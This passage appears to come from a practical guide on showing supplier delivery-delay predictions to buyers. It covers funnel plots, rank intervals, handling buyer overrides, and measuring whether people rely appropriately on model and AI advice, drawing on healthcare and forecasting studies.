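| 4 | 0% to 60% | 0% to 80% |
| 25 | 4% to 36% | 0% to 44% |
| 100 | 12% to 28% | 8% to 32% |
| 200 | 14% to 26% | 12% to 28% |

The limits narrow from left to right, which gives the plot its name. Supplier X, at 50% of 4 orders, lies inside both pairs of limits, while Y, at 30% of 200 orders, lies outside both. The formula is rough for very small suppliers, for which Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend exact limits. If a dot is inside the limits, chance could explain its distance from the average, so its position doesn't show that the supplier is good.

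With k = 2, about 5% of perfectly average suppliers will fall outside the limits by chance, compared with about 0.3% with k = 3. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in infection rates at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen lay outside the 95% limits, but about eight would be expected there by chance. They also estimate that between a third and a half of the hospitals that one US rating system flagged as unusually good or bad were false alarms, because the system used 90% limits.

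In practice, many large suppliers may fall outside the limits because suppliers really do differ, or because the analyst hasn't allowed for the difficulty of their parts. Statisticians call this overdispersion. One correction widens the limits to

r ± k × √(r(1 − r) / n + T²),

where T is the standard deviation of the true rates. With T = 9 points, the upper limit for 200 orders and k = 2 rises from 26% to 39%, and supplier Y falls inside. Y is still worse than average, but plenty of other suppliers are too. The narrow limits are therefore more useful for deciding whether to ask Y for better terms, and the wide ones for deciding whether Y is unusual enough to audit.

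To find out whether its risk scores are useful, a company needs to audit a random sample of its other suppliers as well as those that look worst. The English healthcare regulator did this with trusts. It combined many measures into a risk score, then inspected the riskiest 10% of trusts and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had wrongly reported meeting a standard in 26% of the high-risk checks and 13% of the random ones. The regulator could tell that the scores helped only because it had the random checks for comparison.

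### Rank intervals

A buyer choosing between suppliers may want to know how they compare with one another, not only with the average. A rank interval gives the range of positions that a supplier could plausibly hold. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, calculated rank intervals for clinics by simulation:

1. Represent what is known about each clinic's true success rate by a bell curve around its estimate.
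2. Draw one rate at random from each curve and rank the clinics by these draws.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort each clinic's 10,000 ranks and drop the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span its 95% rank interval.

In one example, three clinics had estimated success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, with overlapping intervals. The clinic at 6% ranked first in 70% of the draws and the clinic at 4% ranked first in 9%, so the ranking was far from certain.

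Marshall and Spiegelhalter ranked 52 British clinics, whose birth rates per treatment ranged from 5% to 24%. Despite these large differences, they could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter. The clinic ranked sixth had carried out only 82 treatments, and they couldn't confidently place it even in the top half. Another fell 22 places in a year, although the change in its birth rate was not statistically significant. A supplier's fall from 10th to 30th may therefore be no reason to complain to the supplier.

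*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) builds the intervals from comparisons of pairs instead. If 10 of 60 suppliers are clearly better than Y and 15 are clearly worse, the interval for Y's rank runs from 11th to 45th. A buyer who asks which suppliers could be the best needs intervals that are all likely to be right at once. These are wider than intervals for one supplier chosen in advance, because about three of 60 separate 95% intervals would be wrong on average. Simple simulations can also give intervals that are too narrow when many true rates are nearly equal. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) reviews newer methods that deal with these near-ties.

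A buyer can still draw some conclusions about how suppliers rank when their intervals overlap. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) gives an example with three intervals, which we can apply to late rates. Suppose supplier J's true rate lies between 10% and 15%, K's between 12% and 30%, and L's between 20% and 28%. The buyer can't tell whether K is better or worse than either of the others, but J is better than L, so L can't be the best of the three.

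Overlapping intervals don't prove that two suppliers are equal either. If two suppliers with 200 orders each have late rates of 20% and 29%, their 95% confidence intervals run from about 14% to 26% and from 23% to 35%. These intervals overlap, but the 9-point difference has a standard error of 4.3 points and is statistically significant if the buyer planned to compare only these two. When a buyer is choosing between two suppliers, the page should show an interval for the difference between their late rates.

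### Traps that more orders do not remove

A supplier that makes difficult parts can look worse than a competitor while being better at everything it makes:

| | Supplier P | Supplier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parts | 1 of 20 late (5%) | 18 of 180 late (10%) |
| Custom parts | 54 of 180 late (30%) | 8 of 20 late (40%) |
| All parts | 55 of 200 late (27.5%) | 26 of 200 late (13%) |

P is more punctual for both kinds of part, but its overall late rate is twice Q's because it makes mostly custom parts. If 8% of standard parts and 35% of custom parts are late across the company, an average supplier would have about 65 late orders with P's mix of parts and about 21 with Q's. P has 15% fewer late orders than expected, and Q has 21% more. In hospitals, adjusting for patients' risk can also widen a gap. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data* reports death rates after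 heart attacks in Queensland of 11.2% at major hospitals and 15.2% at small ones. After adjustment, they were 8.2% and 20.5%.

The model's own predictions could provide the expected number of late orders, but only if supplier history isn't one of its inputs. Otherwise, the model predicts many late orders for a bad supplier, about that many arrive late, and the supplier looks average in the comparison.

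Averages can hide a few very late orders. A supplier that delivers 19 orders on time and one 60 days late has a mean delay of 3 days, as does a supplier that is always 3 days late. If every order has 5 days of slack, only the first supplier causes harm. Its median and 90th percentile delays are both zero, so they don't reveal the problem either. The page should show the longest delay and how many orders were delayed by more than their slack.

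Some delays are the company's own fault, for example if it changes a drawing after placing the order or pays a deposit late. Suppose the company changed the drawings for 30 of supplier Y's 200 orders, and 25 of those 30 were late. Y was late on 35 of the other 170, or 21%, which is close to average. The analyst must leave out all 30 orders, because leaving out only the 25 late ones would make Y look better than it is. Buyers need to record the changes as they happen, because once a delivery is late, each side has a reason to blame the other.

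Finally, a buyer can count a supplier's history twice. Suppose an order would have a 20% chance of being late with an average supplier, but the model predicts 29% because the order is from supplier Y. If the buyer then sees the poor record on Y's page and raises the odds by the same factor again, the estimate becomes 40%. A fee worth paying only above 35% now seems worthwhile, although the buyer has learned nothing new. A line on the page such as "Each order's prediction already includes this record" could prevent this.

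### How managers read these displays

Most experiments on such displays come from healthcare. In *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004), members of hospital boards saw death rates for health service providers in either three league tables or three funnel plots, and named the providers they would act on. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017) report in *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* that members named an average of 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 providers from the three league tables, and 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 from the three funnel plots.

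A display that leads people to act less often is an improvement only if the actions they drop were unnecessary. In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) compared the two displays with 221 Swedish healthcare decision-makers, who could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. They suggested action 44% of the time with league tables and 21% with funnel plots. Their actions were more appropriate on average with funnel plots, but they also missed more cases that needed action. A company that loses far more from missing a bad supplier than from making a needless inquiry might therefore prefer a display that prompts more inquiries.

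Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev gave 170 university students a funnel plot or a league table of 15 hospitals and asked which results chance was unlikely to explain. With the funnel plot, 51% identified the right hospital, compared with 1% with the league table. This gap exaggerates the funnel plot's benefit. The league table had no control limits, so "I can't tell", which half of its readers chose, was a sensible answer. The students then chose between two hospitals with the same percentage but different numbers of patients. The funnel plot didn't help with this choice, as 43% made the statistically better choice with it and 49% with the league table. Similarly, seeing that one supplier is an outlier may not help a buyer choose between two others.

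Professionals did better with control charts, which follow one organization over time and mark the limits of chance variation. In a second experiment, 47 hospital decision-makers saw monthly waiting times with or without control limits and considered whether to investigate the latest month. With the limits, 79% correctly identified the action the chart indicated, compared with 9% without them. 68% said they would take that action, compared with 39%, a difference of only about seven people in this small group.

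Many companies instead use red, amber and green to show how a result compares with a target. Chance can easily change the color. If a supplier delivers 25 orders a month, has a true late rate of 20% and is marked red when more than 25% are late, it will turn red in about 22% of months without getting any worse. Ratings that combine several targets can be just as sensitive to small differences. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge lost one of its three stars because the number of its 417 junior doctors who had signed up to new working hours was four short of the target. In interviews for *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian hospitals, many people worried about red or orange flags caused by unrealistic targets, and one described a board being alarmed by a chance change. Interviews can show that this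 happens but not how often, and they are weaker evidence than the experiments on league tables.

Better charts also help only if reports include them. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined papers from 30 English hospital boards. Only 88 of the 589 charts on quality and safety (15%) gave any sign of how much variation chance could explain, and 13 of the boards had no such chart. Only six of the 72 charts with control limits explained where the limits were.

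*Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) later tested training in control charts at 15 English hospitals. The share of charts with control limits rose by 29 percentage points at hospitals that received the training and by 30 at those still waiting for it. A national campaign was promoting the charts at the same time, and the trial was too small to rule out a large effect of the training in either direction. The researchers also cite two randomized trials in which control charts reduced hospital infections and harm from surgery. Those trials are stronger evidence than survey answers.

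None of these experiments tested a supplier page. Hospital boards compare institutions that they mostly can't replace, while a buyer can move orders elsewhere and sees predictions for open orders beside the supplier's past record. The hospital results are good reason to expect buyers to overreact to a league table of suppliers, but they don't show whether funnel plots or shrunken estimates would help buyers negotiate better terms, choose better suppliers or audit the right factories.

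## Handling overrides, feedback and training

A buyer who disagrees with a prediction can usually type in a different number. Demand planners have long had this option, and they use it often. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four supply chain companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and observed their review meetings. Overall, staff changed 75% of their software's forecasts. The food manufacturer changed 91% and the retailer only about 8%, but the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

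### Which changes helped

With the retailer excluded, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped more than small ones, and lowering a forecast helped more than raising it. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction and so made the forecast worse. If staff had made only the downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points. In a fuller analysis of the same data, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that small changes often reduced accuracy.

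Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters made many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job, or because they had found a story to explain a random swing in sales. A large change is harder to make because a manager may ask about it later, so people tend to make one only when they have good information. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor upward changes to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

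For deliveries, an optimistic override shortens the predicted delay. A buyer who badly wants an order to arrive in time may be too ready to believe it will, so a company should check these overrides first. This is an extrapolation from demand forecasting, but the company could soon test it against its own records.

Turning these results into a rule that only large changes count would be a mistake. Large changes did well because people had good reasons for them, and under such a rule a buyer with a weak reason could just enter a bigger number. Large changes can also do harm. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes a maker of household products whose large changes for sales promotions badly damaged accuracy.

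The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating a high quantile, a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite experiments in which people did this even though they were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy. A buyer who changes "5 days late" to "12 days late" may likewise expect 12 days or may want a safety margin, so the screen needs separate boxes for the expected delay and the margin.

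The evidence has grown since 2007, but the pattern has barely changed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and upward changes were again more likely to do harm. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. More often, they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Correcting the changed forecasts for bias improved them. Software can now make the changes too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model revise the statistical forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence.

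### Overrides in shops and warehouses

These studies measured accuracy, but companies care more about profit. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a 12-month trial that Kesavan and Kushwaha ran at a US car-parts retailer. An algorithm chose poorly selling products to remove from the shelves, and the retailer's buyers overrode more than half of its choices. The researchers randomly assigned shops to follow or ignore these overrides.

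Across more than 30,000 car parts, following buyers' overrides of the algorithm reduced profit by 5.77%. It raised profit by more than 23% for parts new to the market, but these were too few to offset the losses on the rest. The algorithm has no sales history to use for new parts, while buyers hear from suppliers which ones are starting to sell.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. One explanation is that the merchants contributed what they knew and left the calculation to the algorithm. But the two experiments involved different decisions, so they can't show that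 changing inputs is always better than changing outputs.

The idea is still worth copying. If a colleague finds a substitute part for order B, the buyer should be able to change the loss from 8,000 to 1,000 and have the software recalculate whether the fee is worth paying. A button that only rejects the recommendation would leave the wrong loss in the system. Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts don't always increase profit. Correcting a predicted delay from 3 days to 2 adds no profit if the order has 10 days of slack.

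Overrides can also show where to change the software. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packing at Alibaba's warehouses, where workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers knew a better solution, while others avoided instructions that were too complex. The researchers built an algorithm that allowed for these departures, then randomly assigned orders to it or the old one. Among the packages it targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and Sun and colleagues report that average packing time fell by 4.5%. Similarly, if buyers keep adding a week to orders that fall over the Lunar New Year, the analyst should add the holiday to the model.

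### When the buyer knows something the model doesn't

An override is most likely to help when the buyer has relevant information that the model lacks, such as something the supplier said by phone. The hard part is changing the prediction by the right amount, and only for the orders the information concerns.

Many people instead split the difference between their own guess and the model's prediction every time. Suppose the model is much better than the buyer at judging ordinary orders, so the best estimate is its prediction plus the effect of any news:

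| | Model | Buyer's own guess | Halfway between | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 5 days late | 9 days late | 7 days late | 5 days late |
| A broken machine will add 7 days | 5 days late | 13 days late | 9 days late | 12 days late |

If the buyer splits the difference, the estimate is 2 days too far from the model's when there is no news and 3 days too short when there is. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found this habit among people predicting demand for 20 products, and estimate that it increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third, encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's predictions only to account for information it lacked reduced their errors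 by 34%.

A line under each prediction could do the same: "This prediction uses past deliveries, order size and the supplier's confirmed date, but not phone calls, emails or news about the factory."

The wording of the question also matters. A form can ask "How late do you think this order will be?" or "How many days should we add or subtract for things the model doesn't know?" *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proves in simplified models that the second kind of question gives more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. This makes sense because the first question requires a buyer to judge the whole delay again, and they can get any part of it wrong.

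### What an override form should record

Order A has a median predicted delay of 6 days, 10 days of slack and a 0.5% chance that the delay will exceed the slack. The buyer hears that a broken machine will add about 5 days. Moving the whole bell curve 5 days later raises the chance to about 74%. The loss would be 10,000 and the fee for faster shipping is 400, so the fee is worth paying when the chance is above 4%, assuming that faster shipping can still prevent the loss. It is now clearly worth paying. It would be worth paying even if the buyer thought the report had only a 5% chance of being true, because 5% of 74% plus 95% of 0.5% is just over 4%.

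The form for this override could be short:

| Field | Entry for order A |
|---|---|
| Reason | A machine at the factory is broken |
| Source | Call from the sales contact on 4 March |
| Size | Add 5 days |
| Expiry date | 11 March, or when the supplier confirms a new date |
| Action taken | Paid for faster shipping |
| Later comparison | Model: 6 days. Buyer: 11 days. Actual: filled in on delivery |

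Recording the reason and source of each change lets the company learn which kinds of information are useful. In the survey that Fildes and Goodwin report, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A menu of five or six common reasons, with room for a note, would be quicker to fill in and easier to analyze than a blank box.

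The expiry date prevents the screen from counting the same news twice. If the supplier confirms a later delivery date because of the broken machine, the model will raise its prediction, and the buyer's extra 5 days should then disappear. Without an expiry date, the extra days could also remain long after the machine is fixed.

The later comparison shows whether the override helped. Forecasters measure this with forecast value added, the error before a change minus the error after it. If order A arrives 10 days late, the model was off by 4 days and the buyer by 1, so the override reduced the error by 3 days. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps every version of each forecast because the final number alone can't show who improved it.

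The results should be broken down by reason. Suppose a company reviews 100 overrides:

| Reason | Overrides | Model's average error | Buyer's average error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from the supplier | 40 | 7.0 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| "Looks wrong" | 60 | 3.0 days | 3.8 days | −0.8 days |
| All | 100 | 4.6 days | 3.7 days | 0.9 days |

The company would do better to discourage overrides like the 60 without a source, even though the average suggests that buyers should keep overriding as before. The analyst can use the record of action taken to exclude expedited orders from this comparison, since faster shipping can make a correct override look wrong.

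### First estimates, friction and limits

A company can ask buyers for their own estimate before it shows them the model's. This makes them think about the order, but it may also make them reluctant to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, saw an AI system's answer and then revised their own. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, so they would have done much better by accepting every AI answer. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch.

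In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer at the start. They were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with an AI that was right 60% of the time, so they lost little or nothing compared with accepting every answer. The puzzles differed between experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that making a first estimate protects people from over-reliance and risks causing under-reliance. It seems best to ask buyers for a first estimate only when they probably know something, for example when there is an unread email from the supplier.

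Other designs slow people down after they have seen the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of them on 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered first and then saw advice from a language model. The advice was either plain or used one of the three designs: a warning to check it, highlighting on its uncertain words, or hints instead of an answer. All three designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on good and bad advice alike. Only the warning helped people rely on advice more appropriately, and only for the logic questions. People also took much longer when they were given hints.

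A prompt on all 200 orders would therefore take a lot of time, and the buyer would soon dismiss it without reading it. It makes more sense to show one only before an expensive mistake, such as cancelling the fee for an order with a large expected loss.

Letting people change a prediction within limits is meant to keep them from abandoning the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts slightly. The size of the allowed change made little difference. A small allowance therefore reduces accuracy only slightly and may keep a skeptical buyer using the model. However, a limit of 2 days would have blocked the 5-day correction to order A, and the company studies suggest that large, well-founded changes are the most valuable. A reasonable compromise is to allow small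 changes freely and larger ones whenever the buyer gives a reason and a source.

A company can also let the AI decide some cases and have people decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking and concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and otherwise show its prediction to people and let them decide. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated that a similar policy would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. This policy is risky for purchase orders because the model can be confident about an order from a factory that burned down yesterday. The software could avoid asking the buyer to review routine orders, but the buyer must still be able to open one and report news about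 it.

### Practice and past accuracy

People can learn when to doubt a model through practice, if they see the outcomes. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, asked 1,565 people to estimate the number of dots in an image, with advice from an algorithm. In the main part of the experiment, the algorithm counted only small areas near the edges, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low. Some people saw an explanation of this method, and some learned the right number after each of the 16 rounds. Both groups followed the algorithm less, but only the people who learned the right numbers made better estimates. The explanation seems to have made some people's estimates worse.

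Feedback was less helpful in the business-forecast experiment described earlier, where it increased people's reliance on both good and bad advice. This is probably because the dot-counting algorithm always erred in the same direction, which people could learn to expect, whereas they had no warning when a business forecast was bad. Biermann and colleagues also varied the images so that the algorithm was sometimes accurate, and people then gave it more weight. Practice should therefore focus on errors that people can learn to recognize.

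A buyer who waits two months for each delivery learns slowly, but practice on past orders can speed this up. A company could show a new buyer 30 of them, one at a time, with the prediction and the other information available when it was made. The buyer would decide whether to change the prediction and then see the actual delay. The set should include cases in which an email contained information the model lacked, and many in which a worrying email turned out not to matter. If all 30 were well-known failures of the model, the buyer would learn to override it too often.

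A record of past accuracy is easier to provide than practice, but a single overall figure seems to help little. The people who read that the AI was right 76% of the time still rejected much of its good advice. In the stock price experiment by Tse and colleagues, figures for average error also did little to help people without practice. Showing the model's record beside the buyer's own for similar orders may help more: "On your last 25 changes without a source, the model was closer 17 times."

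### Working with a language model

People may add more value when they can read the reasoning behind a recommendation. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people play a classroom game in which they ordered stock over many periods. A standard formula recommended how much to order. A language model could then revise that recommendation using what it knew about the product and the season. The researchers scored profit as a share of the most that anyone could earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over:

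| How the orders were decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 38% |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 47% |
| Language model, using the formula | 48% |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 46% |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 53% |

People therefore did best when they made the final decision with the language model's help. But this could have happened if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, with nobody doing better than both they and the model would have done alone. Baek and colleagues tested this by comparing the spread of scores. Suppose 80% of people would score 50% or less even if each could use the better of their own decisions and the model's. If only 40% of those working with the model score that low, at least 40% must have gained from working together. By this method,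 at least 30% to 60% of people gained, depending on the product.

People seem to have helped most when something unusual happened. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on their way. The language model didn't always detect this, and people ordered more than it recommended. The buyer faces a similar problem, since a lost shipment may look normal in the company's records. But the players saw the results of their decisions every period and managed one product at a time. A buyer with 200 orders can't read an explanation for each. The researchers also acknowledge that stronger models could narrow or reverse the advantage of leaving the final decision to people.

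An explanation helps only if the reader can use it to find mistakes. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a language model's explanation to its answer. People given explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those given probabilities, although this difference just missed statistical significance. On logic questions, however, people given explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those given the answer alone and 47.0% for those given probabilities, and they corrected nearly half of the AI's errors. A reader can check a logical argument line by line, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern.

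Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. For delays, the results suggest giving reasons the buyer can check. A warning could show "The shipment has not left the port, and the last scan was nine days ago," which the buyer can confirm with one call, instead of "Several risk factors are elevated."

### Preparing users for false alarms

Suppose the screen flags 20 orders, each with a 30% chance of being harmfully late. If nobody intervenes, the expected number of harmfully late orders is

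20 × 0.3 = 6,

and the other 14 will arrive in time. A buyer who takes a flag to mean "this order will be late" will conclude that the model is wrong 70% of the time, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

Acting on the flags can still be well worth it. If expediting an order costs 400 and a late order loses 8,000, expediting all 20 costs 8,000 and prevents an expected loss of 48,000. But if expediting works, all 20 orders will arrive on time, and the successful warnings will look like false alarms because the buyer can't tell which six orders would have been late.

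Discouraging runs also happen by chance. If the orders are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least five flagged orders in a row will arrive on time. The buyer should hear about such runs in advance. However, if nobody intervenes and no more than one of the 20 orders is late, the analyst should check the model, because the chance of that is less than 1%.

In LeClerc's road-salting experiments, students soon gave up on correct advice that often looked wrong, but showing the chance of freezing beside the advice helped. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. People also rejected correct advice more often when it came from the less reliable system,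 but not if the screen showed how the system had calculated its scores. Showing the calculation did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable system.

Flagging an order that then arrives in time is a different kind of error from the wrong advice in that experiment, because a 30% risk is not a prediction that the order will be late. The wording should make this clear. "Worth checking: 30% chance of missing the production date" is better than "Late", and a line above the list could add "We expect about 14 of these 20 orders to arrive in time without any action."

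The same numbers should appear again when the results are in. A monthly summary might read, "You left 50 flagged orders alone. We expected 15 to be late, and 13 were." Orders the buyer expedited belong on a separate line, such as "You expedited 30 flagged orders, and 29 arrived in time. We expected about 9 to be late without your help."

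## Testing whether people rely appropriately

Most of the displays and wording suggested so far come from experiments on students, bus riders or hospital staff, so a company needs to test them on its own buyers. It can do this in three stages, each slower and more expensive than the one before:

| Stage | What buyers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | Answer questions about orders on the screen | Whether they read the numbers correctly | Whether they act on them |
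| Simulated task | Decide what to do about past orders, for a bonus | Whether they follow the model on the right orders | Whether they would do so on a busy day with 200 orders |
| Randomized trial | Do their normal work with the old or the new screen | Whether the new screen lowers costs | Why it does or doesn't |

A comprehension test needs only about ten buyers. If one buyer in five misreads the screen in a particular way, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. The questions should have definite answers, such as "What is the chance that order B arrives more than 5 days late?" They should also match the buyer's real decisions, because people can misread the band and still find the days that need action, as the hospital staff did. Buyers can also get a perfect score and still not use the numbers. The road-salting students saw that the chance of freezing was 20% but often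 left the roads unsalted.

In the simulated task, buyers work through past orders one at a time, using only the information available at the time. For each order, they give a first answer, see the screen and then make a final decision. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or workers recruited online, and about a third used a simulated AI system. A company can avoid both weaknesses by testing its own buyers on its model's real past predictions.

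Bo and colleagues paid people bonuses for correct answers given both before and after they saw the advice. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to hedge by giving two different answers, to be surer of earning something. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, removes that incentive.

### Why agreement, trust and confidence mislead

The simplest measures of reliance are how often people's final answers agree with the model's and how often they switch to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the model was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI system's advice improved people's decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

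Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in behavior. Even if their answers matched their behavior perfectly, they would show only how much people relied on the system, not whether that reliance was appropriate.

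Confidence can be a misleading measure of whether people rely on advice appropriately. On the logic questions that Bo and colleagues used, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. A screen that makes buyers more confident may therefore be making them more confident in their mistakes. Surveys are still useful for finding out whether a screen is confusing or annoying.

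### A two-sided measure

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring reliance with two rates. Both exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right advice / all cases where the advice was right and the first answer wrong

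Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right first answer / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose buyers judge whether each order will miss its production date, and they disagree with the model on 100 orders. The model is right on 60 of these, and the buyers switch to its answer on 45 of the 60, so their relative AI reliance is 45 / 60 = 75%. The buyers are right on the other 40 and keep their answer on 20 of them, so their relative self-reliance is 20 / 40 = 50%.

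The buyers were right on 65 of the 100 orders. They would have been right on 60 if they had always followed the model, on 40 if they had never followed it, and on about 53 if they had switched on 65 orders chosen at random. They were therefore partly able to tell good predictions from bad ones, although they still accepted half of the bad ones. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 64% to 86% for the share of good predictions accepted and from about 35% to 65% for the share of bad ones. The intervals should be wider if the 100 orders came from only a few buyers.

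Bo and colleagues divide the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice that they follow. Here the ratio is 75% / 50% = 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean that buyers followed good and bad advice equally often. A buyer who follows 3% of the good advice and 1% of the bad has a ratio of 3 despite ignoring almost all the good advice, so a company should also look at the two rates separately.

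*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples of similar cases raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only marked the important features. However, they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look successful.

The two rates also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI system. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI:

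| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.5% |

People who saw only the advice switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice, so they seem mostly to have stuck to their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. There is better evidence of this among people who also saw the highlighted words, who switched to right advice about 8 percentage points more often than to wrong advice.

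The AI in this experiment was right on 86% of reviews overall, but to get enough errors to study, the researchers showed people a selection on which it was right only half the time. A company can do the same and then weight the results to match its model's actual error rate. Buyers who see so many errors may still become warier than they would be in normal use.

### Adapting the measure to delays in days

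A predicted delay is rarely exactly right, so Bo and colleagues' method for numerical estimates suits delays better. They judged advice against the person's own first estimate. For delays, this takes three rules:

1. Leave out orders where the first estimate and the prediction are within a day of each other. (Bo and colleagues used a margin of 10%, but 10% of a zero-day delay is nothing.)
2. Count the prediction as good if it was closer to the actual delay than the first estimate was.
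3. Count the buyer as following the model if the weight of advice is above 0.5.

Four orders show how this works:

| | First estimate | Model | Final estimate | Actual delay | Weight of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order D | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.75 | Rightly followed |
| Order E | 12 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.14 | Under-reliance |
| Order F | 12 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 0.14 | Rightly kept |
| Order G | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.63 | Over-reliance |

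The two rates can count an improvement as over-reliance. In Order G, the buyer's first estimate was closer than the model's, so moving towards the model counts as over-reliance, even though it cut the buyer's error from 3 days to 2. When the truth lies between two estimates, an estimate between them can be more accurate than either. The analyst should therefore also report the average error before and after buyers see the prediction.

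The threshold in the third rule also has a large effect. These are Bo and colleagues' results for people who estimated the number of beans in a jar with plain advice:

| What counts as following | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at all (weight above 0.01) | 91% | 15% |
| Moving more than halfway (above 0.5) | 80% | 39% |
| Moving nearly all the way (above 0.99) | 47% | 68% |

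The same people seem to over-rely heavily by the first definition and under-rely by the last. A company should set the threshold before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that makes the new screen look good.

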